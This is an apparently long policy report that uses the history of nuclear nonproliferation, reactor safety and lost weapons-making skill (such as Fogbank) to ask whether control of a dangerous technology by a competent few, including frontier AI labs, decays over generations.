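# Do safety regimes that leave dangerous technology to a competent few weaken over generations? The historical record and frontier AI

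## What it means to leave a dangerous technology to a few

Societies have often left a dangerous technology to a small group who know how to handle it and kept it from everyone else. A pharmacist may release morphine only against a doctor's prescription, and a state that owns nuclear weapons lets only selected crews near them. The question here is whether such arrangements weaken over generations, as more outsiders become able to do what the group does and as its members retire. It matters for AI because a handful of companies now hold the most capable models, known as frontier AI, and decide who may use them and with what safeguards. Many AI safety plans assume that these companies, or the officials who supervise them, can keep that control. There is time to build other defences behind such arrangements if they usually last for decades, but those defences have to come first if the arrangements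 usually fail within a few years.

The *competent minority* is the small group of people or organisations trusted by law or custom, because of their skill, to hold or control a dangerous capability. A *gatekeeper* is a person or body that decides who may have the capability, such as a doctor, a licensing office, a laboratory or an inspectorate. The two often overlap, but a reactor operator belongs to the competent minority without having any say over who else may run a reactor. The *guarded population* is everyone whose access the gatekeepers must control. It grows as the capability gets cheaper or better known, and may range from a few dozen governments, for a weapon that takes an industrial effort to build, to everyone with a laptop, for a program that runs on one.

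"Generation" is also ambiguous. A human generation, from parents to children, is the right unit for public memory and for hazards like radioactive waste that outlive the people who made them. For an institution, the right unit is the *work generation* of about 20 years, the time in which its staff is largely replaced and the last people who remember why a rule exists leave. AI also has the *model generation*, the interval between one leading model and the next, which is now a matter of months. At six months per model, forty model generations fit into one work generation. Control over an AI capability could therefore fail before any laboratory has had to replace its founding staff. A few good years at an AI company are also almost no evidence about how it will behave once its founding staff have left.

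### Two ways to fail

*Diffusion* happens when outsiders gain a capability without needing the gatekeepers, through falling costs, published knowledge, theft or independent invention. It can happen even when every gatekeeper works flawlessly. Diffusion is slower when the capability depends on a *choke point*, a scarce input such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, or on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. In *substitution*, a related process, demand moves to a source that the gatekeepers do not control, as when a buyer who cannot get an export licence finds a foreign supplier. In AI, the release of an *open-weight model* is an unusually abrupt form of diffusion, because anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters, and nobody can recall them.

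*Internal decay* is the loss of skill, attention, independence or commitment among the gatekeepers themselves. It can happen even if outsiders are no more capable than before. In *The Faustian Bargain*, a comment on nuclear power sent to the US Atomic Energy Commission, Allen Kneese, a specialist in cost-benefit analysis, wrote that "continued success can lead to reduced vigilance." He was thinking of the fire that killed three American astronauts in a programme that was supposedly taking every precaution. A long run without accidents is hard to interpret, because it could precede a failure of vigilance or show that the gatekeepers are good at their job.

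A regime can also loosen its rules for good reasons. *Justified relaxation* is loosening rules because the danger proved smaller, or the cost of control larger, than people had thought. It can look identical to decay from outside, since both can bring fewer inspections and more licences. The difference is that justified relaxation rests on better evidence about the danger or the cost, and people can disagree for a long time about whether such evidence exists. Nuclear waste is an example. In his 1979 essay *Nuclear Energy*, the American reactor physicist Alvin Weinberg considered 1,000 years of isolation enough, since by then the waste would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. Kneese worked from estimates of at least 200,000 years. A government that cut the required period from 200,000 years to 1,000 would be justified on Weinberg's figures but reckless on Kneese's. Kneese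 also argued that physicists and economists could not legitimately settle the question, because the hazard falls on people many generations away. He wanted an explicit vote in Congress.

Whether a regime is weakening is partly measurable:

- **Capable outsiders.** Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, guessed that of 150 sovereign countries no more than about three dozen were potential builders of nuclear weapons over the next two generations. Capability is easier to count than intention, and a rising count can sit alongside a stable number of actual holders.
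- **Lag.** For AI this is the time between a capability's first appearance in a controlled model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A shrinking lag means that each act of restraint buys less time.
- **Breaches.** Accidents, thefts and unauthorised uses all count, with the usual trouble that better detection also pushes the number up.
- **Enforcement load**, meaning the applications, inspections or investigations that each member of staff has to handle.
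- **Skill of the staff**, which shows in test results, experience and unfilled posts. It is the hardest of these to see from outside, because an inspector whom nobody ever tests looks much like a good one.

Diffusion should first change the number of outsiders and the lag, while internal decay should first change the skill of the staff. Either can increase breaches and enforcement load, so a rise in those alone does not show which is the cause.

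### Weinberg's permanent cadre

Weinberg made the best-known case that a technology might need a competent minority for as long as it exists. He had helped design the wartime plutonium reactors and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955 to 1973. According to Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, he promoted nuclear energy tirelessly throughout his career. Yet in the early 1970s he wrote that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain", in which society gets an inexhaustible source of energy and in return must supply expertise, vigilance and stability of a kind it is not used to supplying.

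The argument starts from a physical fact. A large reactor holds about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, where one curie is roughly the activity of a gram of radium. Operators can stop the chain reaction, but they cannot stop the decay, and a week after shutdown the fuel may still give off 8,500 kilowatts of heat. Without cooling it melts. This will be just as true in 500 years, Weinberg pointed out, so somebody competent has to be there in 500 years. He wanted the nuclear system to have "a sort of immortality", and his model was the Dutch dikes, which a cadre of dedicated professionals had maintained for about 1,000 years. (Social scientists later gave the name *institutional constancy* to this kind of faithful performance over many work generations.)

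In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1977), Weinberg proposed building such a cadre by packing 1,000 American reactors into about 100 sites of ten each. The sites and the land for waste would take up some 5,000 square miles, and perhaps 200,000 people would run them under wartime levels of security. He wanted the reactors isolated, and he thought a big site would give professionals enough colleagues to form a tradition. In the 1979 essay he added that a large site develops an organisational memory, so that a mishap on Unit 2 is unlikely to recur on Unit 4 five years later. In the actual industry, 27 of the 41 American utilities that ran nuclear plants had a single reactor. Utilities paid a plant superintendent about $40,000, a fifth of what the company's president earned, while a Boeing 747 pilot got $100,000, perhaps half of the airline president's salary. Weinberg thought the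 utilities had mistaken a reactor for another kind of boiler. He also worried about boredom, since the job consists largely of waiting for something that rarely happens.

Kneese had already rejected the comparison with the Dutch dikes. He wrote that no large part of humanity depends on them for its existence, and that the North Sea had breached them in the 1950s. He believed that nobody had died, but the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, which strengthens his point. He also argued that every government had lasted only an instant compared with the half-life of plutonium. Weinberg conceded some of this, and admitted that nobody could guarantee the permanence of an institution founded today.

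A cadre also has to keep the members who bring bad news, and Weinberg's own career illustrates the difficulty. Roberto and Nestor recount that his concerns about reactor safety brought him into growing conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission and with Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw it. Late in 1972 he learned that he would lose the directorship.

### The arithmetic of many holders

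The part of Weinberg's argument that applies most easily to other technologies is a multiplication. If each reactor has a probability *p* of melting down in a year, *N* reactors should have *pN* meltdowns a year on average. Weinberg took *p* from a 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, which put it at 1 in 20,000 for the ordinary water-cooled reactors of the time. He assumed that later designs would be no worse. The last column below gives the chance of at least one meltdown in a work generation of 20 years, which is 1 − e^(−20*pN*) if accidents are independent.

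| Reactors | Expected meltdowns per year | Average interval | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 200 years | 10% |
| 500 | 0.025 | 40 years | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 20 years | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 years | over 99.9% |

Nobody in the bottom row is any more careless than anybody in the top row. Constant care per holder does not give constant safety when holders multiply. To keep the interval at 20 years while going from 1,000 reactors to 10,000, every operator would have to become ten times safer. (Rasmussen's study expected only a quarter of meltdowns to break open the containment above ground, so 10,000 reactors would produce a large release about every eight years rather than every two.)

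Weinberg agreed that a risk of 1 in 20,000 was acceptable to a utility with one reactor. But the public reacts to the total risk from all reactors, just as regulators ground every DC-10 in the world when too many of them malfunction. As Weinberg put it two years later, "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere." By the same reasoning, he was relaxed about small systems. American uranium reserves could fuel between 600 and 900 conventional reactors for 30 years, which is 18,000 to 27,000 reactor-years, or about one expected meltdown. He saw no need for an immortal priesthood to manage that, because his stringent requirements were for a system that was both very large and permanent.

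The weakest number here is *p*, which Rasmussen himself thought could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown after someone had left two valves closed. As far as Weinberg could tell, the study had not considered that sequence. Chauncey Starr, of the electric utilities' research institute, estimated even odds of a similar incident in every 400 reactor-years, which for 200 reactors means about one every three years. The value of *N* also never came close to the one in the table's bottom row. In *The future of nuclear energy*, Weinberg (1981) counted about 500 large reactors in 36 countries, including those still on the way. The table is therefore a poor forecast of nuclear accidents, though it remains a good argument about how risk scales.

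It also treats *p* as the same for every holder and in every year. But Kneese argued that as nuclear power spread, many plants would go to countries with less technical competence and more appetite for risk, so the average *p* would rise along with *N*. And if success makes holders less vigilant, *p* rises over time even if *N* stays the same. The same reasoning applies if *N* is the number of states with a nuclear bomb, or of people running their own copy of an AI model.

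### Hazards that shrink with experience

The contrary intuition, that institutions learn, deserves as much weight. If the accident rate *p* falls faster than the system's size *N* rises, a growing system gets safer. Weinberg's 1979 essay includes an example. Around 1960 the Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lundberg (misnamed Lindstrom in the essay) calculated that if air travel kept growing at a constant accident rate, there would be several serious accidents a day by about 2000. Air travel did keep growing, but the accident rate fell, and Weinberg wrote in 1979 that flying had already become much safer per passenger mile. American reactor designers hoped for similar progress, with a legislated target of one meltdown per million reactor-years for the next type of reactor. At that rate, 10,000 reactors would average one meltdown per century.

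Weinberg even thought that Three Mile Island might save nuclear energy, because utility managers now understood what they were responsible for. He left open whether the industry was learning fast enough. He was still optimistic in *New Life for Nuclear Power*, a 2003 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, and believed that the world could manage 4,000 reactors in about 500 guarded parks. Harold Feiveson of Princeton preferred to give up nuclear energy rather than accept the risk of weapons spreading in such a world. Weinberg's essay also mentions alarming corrosion discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, apparently caused by a breakdown in management and operating practices. The discovery came more than two decades after Three Mile Island, or about one work generation.

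Learning of this sort seems to need accidents that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to study. A regime meant to prevent something from ever happening provides few such lessons, and those running it may not notice that it has decayed. Learning also works best for holders who want to be safe. It does much less to stop outsiders who want the capability for its dangerous uses, because they learn too.

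Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, so this report examines six historical cases from arms control, export control and professional licensing. They are not a random sample, but they deliberately include regimes that held or improved as well as regimes that failed, since failures alone would have made the answer look obvious.

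## Nuclear weapons: why only nine states have them

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of leaving a dangerous technology to a few, and probably the most successful. Eighty-one years after the first test, nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The regime is meant to keep them from every other government, and a few dozen of those could now build a bomb if they chose. Few of the states that gained the ability to build one have done so, contrary to what most experts expected around 1960.

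### A monopoly of four years

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible one, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a few months after the report circulated. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence the design, which saved time, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors themselves. The American monopoly lasted four years, or a fifth of a work generation, against a determined rival with heavy industry.

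Early in 1946, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer doing much of the technical thinking, proposed a plan more ambitious than secrecy. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. No government has proposed leaving nuclear weapons technology more fully to a competent minority. The committee rejected the alternative of inspecting nationally run plants because it expected rival states to work against the inspectors constantly and good scientists to avoid a job that consisted only of policing. It thought an authority that did the dangerous work itself would attract people who understood it, and that any state that seized one of its plants would give everyone else a clear warning.

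Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added two conditions. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first, discussing controls later and keeping the veto. Each proposal put all the early risk on one side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the Americans were still armed, while the Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check what Stalin was doing. The UN's commission approved the American version in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

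Perhaps no sequence would have worked. Asterisk quotes Andrei Gromyko, who had delivered the Soviet reply, as writing some 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. This is one man's recollection, but it is consistent with how quickly the Soviet programme moved. If he was right, the Baruch Plan failed because neither leader saw the bomb as a common danger, and the dispute over the veto mattered less.

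### The wave that never came

Once two states had nuclear weapons, forecasters began to expect many more. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in March 1960, just after the first French test, that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. According to Asterisk, the scholar Moeed Yusuf reviewed the forecasts made from 1949 to 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

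Kennedy was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The list proved more accurate than Kennedy's total. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India tested a device the next year, and South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. The other four never built one. The list omitted Pakistan and North Korea, both much poorer than most of the countries on it. Four states had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke, so the net increase in 63 years is five.

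It would be unfair to blame the forecasters for the whole gap between 25 nuclear states and nine. Fear of a world with that many nuclear states was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so the forecasts may have helped prevent what they predicted. But the forecasters also wrongly assumed that states able to build a bomb would intend to build one. The CIA made a similar mistake after India's test. It had expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but within a year of the test it was listing ten candidates. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built a bomb since.

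How many states could build a bomb now depends on how long they would have. Robichaud, in an essay from about 2023, counts some two dozen with a degree of *nuclear latency*, meaning that they keep the ability to build a bomb without building one. In *Almost Nuclear*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) counted roughly 30 countries that had at some time built a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, though many of these plants were small and experimental. Weinberg guessed three dozen in 1978. A reasonable estimate is that half a dozen unarmed states, Japan the most obvious, could have a bomb within a couple of years of deciding to build one, and 25 to 40 could within a decade. On that estimate, fewer than a third of the states that could have the bomb within a decade already have it.

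### How the treaty and the inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. It was weak at first because France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out in the early years.

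The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does the inspecting, under rules that it calls *safeguards*. They work like this:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).
2. Each facility keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does of its cash, and the state reports them to Vienna.
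3. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left behind last time.
4. If the state has also accepted the *Additional Protocol*, a stricter agreement dating from 1997, it hands over much more information, and inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities.
5. If something doesn't add up, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 states. The board can declare the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members uses a veto. Those are the same five states that the treaty allows to keep the bomb.

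The accounting rests on one sum. For any period,

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*.

This discrepancy would be zero if plants could measure perfectly, but none can. The agency asks whether it could hide a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). It aims to detect the loss of that much weapon-ready material within a month. But measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. A factory that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Accountants, like Weinberg's reactor operators, provide less protection as the industry grows, even if they are as careful as before.

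A worse gap was that accounts cover only what a state chooses to declare. Iraq's declared material passed inspection through the 1980s while Iraq ran a large secret programme, and the world found out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The response, the Additional Protocol, is voluntary and, according to Asterisk, in force in 140 states. Even with these rules, a state can enrich uranium until it is a short step from a weapon without breaking any of them. Inspectors can give warning, but they can't physically stop a state from building a weapon.

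### Why most states abstained

The bomb has a real choke point, and the choke point is material rather than knowledge. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium is much harder, because it takes large plants and years of work. Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, compared the dedicated weapons projects of different periods:

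| Projects launched | Number | Succeeded | Average time to a bomb, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| From 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

This is surprising, because the technology was getting older and better known. Hymans mostly blames bad management, because the later projects belonged to regimes whose leaders bullied and micromanaged their scientists. Export controls tightened over the same years, so his comparison can't separate the two causes, and seventeen projects is a small sample. But it shows that published knowledge alone did not make the bomb easy to build. The choke point also can't explain why some countries that could have built a bomb didn't. Japan has enriched uranium and separated plutonium on its own soil for decades, and Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium.

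Security guarantees explain why some states have not built nuclear weapons. After India's test, the United States renewed its promises to defend European and Asian allies that had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc. South Korea is the clearest example. Park Chung Hee, its leader, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s after President Nixon withdrew an American division, and cancelled the purchase of a French plutonium plant when Washington called the whole alliance into question. But Britain and France built the bomb as members of NATO, and Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to any alliance. Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and neither had a guarantee of protection against the other. They wound down their programmes after civilian governments replaced military rule, and then began to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

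*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, even though sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea. Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2001, together with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. From the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by law, countries that depended heavily on the United States largely stopped starting weapons programmes. The states that still started them were isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed rarely worked. Countries deterred by the threat were never sanctioned, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out these successes. Treaty membership and export controls were growing in the same period, which makes it hard to give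 sanctions all the credit.

Measuring the effect of the treaty itself has the opposite problem, because comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look effective even if it isn't. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have the bomb, while of the roughly 190 states that joined without one, only North Korea has built it. But the states that joined may never have wanted it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states are tempted and have a 30% chance of starting a programme whether or not they join, while the other 80 have no chance of starting one. Suppose also that 76 of the uninterested states join, but only 8 of the tempted ones do. On average, 2.9% of members and 22.5% of non-members then start a programme. Non-members are nearly eight times as likely to start one, even though the treaty in this example has no effect.

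In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used each government's record on other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join treaties in general. They then compared NPT members with non-members that had been about as likely to join, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw comparison of members and non-members, and it suggests that the treaty restrains some states. But a government's general inclination to join treaties is only a proxy for its private view of nuclear weapons. Also, because nearly every state has now joined the NPT, most of the useful comparisons come from the treaty's first two decades.

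Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. The treaties by which whole regions have renounced nuclear weapons fit this view, beginning with Latin America in 1967, where all 33 countries eventually signed. But a strong norm and a lack of interest would look much the same in the data. Most governments have no enemy that a bomb would help against, and would have gone without one under almost any rules.

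These explanations probably work together. The great majority of states never wanted nuclear weapons. For the couple of dozen that were tempted, the choke point made the project slow and visible, which gave allies years to threaten, reassure or bribe them. If anyone could assemble a bomb in a month, allies would have no time to intervene, however strong the alliances were and however many states had joined the treaty.

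### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. The countries that controlled nuclear technology had willingly shared it, and the American Atoms for Peace programme had spent two decades spreading its civilian uses to win friends. The suppliers then tightened their controls by agreeing a list of items to export only under safeguards and forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Asterisk reports that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had risen from 46 to 91 by the treaty's first review conference in 1975.

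Pakistan got round the new controls with an insider. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, and took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s and tested in 1998. Khan's network meanwhile sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a bomb design to Libya, until Western governments exposed it in 2003. Khan was one person inside the competent minority, and he did more for proliferation than published physics did. Robichaud judges that the controls held up surprisingly well against him. That seems generous, because although Libya gave up its programme, the centrifuges at the centre of the present crisis with Iran descend from Khan's designs.

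The United States also made exceptions to its nonproliferation policy when they served its interests. It waived sanctions on Pakistan for most of the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule that India's nuclear test had prompted.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They soon found that the plutonium it had declared did not match their samples. A deal in 1994 froze the known plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 under its exit clause, which requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The agency had caught North Korea cheating, but China and South Korea feared a war or a collapse on their borders, and nobody was willing to accept the consequences of stopping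 it. No state has joined the nine in the 20 years since that test, which is one work generation.

### The regime at the end of 2026

Iran has put more strain on the inspectors than any state since North Korea. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 agreement that had capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, citing its failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that an attempt to restart inspections failed that autumn, while the Security Council restored its old sanctions.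 A second American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the first attacks. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities, which agrees with the agency's public warning of up to ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran knows where the material is now. Inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power plant this year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency said in November it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Euronews published *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) on the same day.

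Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blames any non-compliance on the attacks. The dates only partly support this. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the board found Iran non-compliant a day before the first bombs fell, but the near-total blackout did begin with the bombing. Two nuclear-armed states attacked facilities that were under inspection, and other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors does not make them safer.

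The dispute also caused the NPT's eleventh review conference to end without an agreed document in New York on 22 May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about nearly everything else, but worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the commitments removed, including a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and a call for a new American–Russian treaty. Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, so a single failure means little, but Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of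 a Gridlock*, points out that three had never before failed in a row.

By then *New START*, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, had expired. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and until 5 February 2026 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year but got no formal answer. The United States wants a new treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and restrains China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks for now. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does.

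Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference that the nuclear powers could not expect other states to meet their treaty obligations while neglecting their own. Her complaint is fair, but the historical record only modestly supports it as a prediction. The superpowers' arsenals grew until the mid-1980s, when they peaked at around 70,000 warheads, and states kept joining the treaty throughout.

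American allies' doubts about American protection look like a more immediate danger. South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in January 2023 that the country might need its own bomb, and polls there regularly find more than 70% in favour. In November 2025 Washington agreed to support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use, which would shorten the time Seoul needed to build a weapon if it ever wanted one. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons, and European governments have been discussing whether French and British weapons could replace American ones. None of this amounts to a weapons programme. But if guarantees restrained the richest latent states, doubt about the guarantees should weaken that restraint, and these states could build weapons fastest.

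### Old age or changed interests

The president of the review conference, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, offered the ageing theory when he told delegates that the NPT is an old treaty and that at that age "even some of the best machines can start to creak." The treaty's history doesn't fit very well with the idea that age is the main cause, because the regime was feeble when it was new in 1970 and at its best in the 1990s. During that decade France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined, members made the treaty permanent, and the agency got the Additional Protocol, all more than 20 years after the treaty opened for signature.

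The IAEA's two referrals of Iran, 20 years apart, offer a better test. In February 2006 its board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour, and both later voted for sanctions. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, but this time Russia and China voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that their vetoes make new penalties unlikely. The inspectors had not become worse at their work. In November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported the Western powers' complaint that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle. The main change over those 20 years was in what the great powers wanted. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*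 (2026) likewise blames the failed conference on the Iran war and on the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament.

So most of the damage so far comes from a change of interests among the strongest members, and internal decay has played a smaller part. It has played some part, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes funding cuts at the State Department, the energy department's non-proliferation office and the intelligence director's office, which leave the United States less able to negotiate and verify a successor to New START even if it wants one. (Whether the people who guard and build the weapons are losing their skill is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

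A dispute between governments can also hamper inspections after it ends. Inspectors account for nuclear material by starting from a known stock, and they no longer have one for Iran. If Iran readmitted them, they would have to start from an estimate of what it held in June 2025, minus whatever the bombing destroyed or buried. That estimate would inevitably be off by a few kilograms, and 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for a nuclear weapon.

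## Weapons crews, bomb builders and inspectors: how guardians lose skill

Much of the skill needed to build a nuclear weapon is tacit, so outsiders have to learn it again. This makes it harder for others to join the competent minority, but the skill can also be lost when the people who have it retire. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has published extensively about its own lapses.

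### Skill that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, passes from person to person, so it can die out if one generation doesn't practise it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could die out this way. The conventional answer was that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the basic physics has been public for decades.

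The two sociologists studied the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the later programmes of other states. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, asking how designers worked rather than what they had designed. The designers described their work as closer to a craft than to applied physics. According to the later version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a recruit who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and found that it couldn't be done. Computer programs did most of the calculation, but designers had to judge when to trust them, which they learned by watching their predictions fail in tests.

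If that is right, after a long enough break in designing and testing, later builders could not fully use the documents left to them and would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that two generations would be long enough, and thought this might happen by accident in a country that kept its weapons but stopped making new ones.

A much shorter break, the voluntary US halt to testing from 1958 to 1961, had already caused trouble. Older staff recalled that as senior people left, the younger ones came to trust their computer programs completely. A test after the break showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. Modern programs might do better than the crude ones of that time, but the danger was overconfidence more than ignorance. Senior Los Alamos staff had the same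 worry in 1993, when they expected that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

There are two reasons to discount some of this. Many designers opposed a ban on testing, and MacKenzie acknowledges that their testimony might partly have been an attempt to protect their jobs. Anyone relearning how to build nuclear weapons would also know that it is possible, and could borrow skills from related civilian and military work. Some people want the knowledge to be lost. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

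The United States stopped nuclear testing again in September 1992. A designer who was 30 then is 64 now, so few people still at work have seen one of their own designs tested. The laboratories have replaced tests with much better simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and close inspection of ageing parts. Their directors report every year on whether the stockpile needs a test, and for decades they said it did not. Some laboratory scientists say they understand the weapons better than their predecessors did. They may be right about the physics even if the judgement that designers gained from testing is disappearing, and without a test it is hard to know how much that judgement still matters.

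### Fogbank

Manufacturing skill is easier to check, because a plant either produces usable material or doesn't. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, began refurbishing the W76, a submarine warhead. It needed a material code-named Fogbank, which American plants had last made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, explains why NNSA no longer knew how to make it. NNSA's predecessors had kept few records, almost all the experts had retired or left, and the only old facility that remained was a small pilot plant.

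NNSA knew this from the start. It listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and planned to do three things about it:

- **Build a new plant early**, leaving two years to relearn the process. The plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules.
- **Practise in the pilot plant** in the meantime. The agency moved the money to other programmes in 2003, and although it paid for more work from 2004, it did less than it had planned.
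- **Develop a substitute.** It dropped this idea until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure that it could do so again.

The third mistake is remarkable because NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

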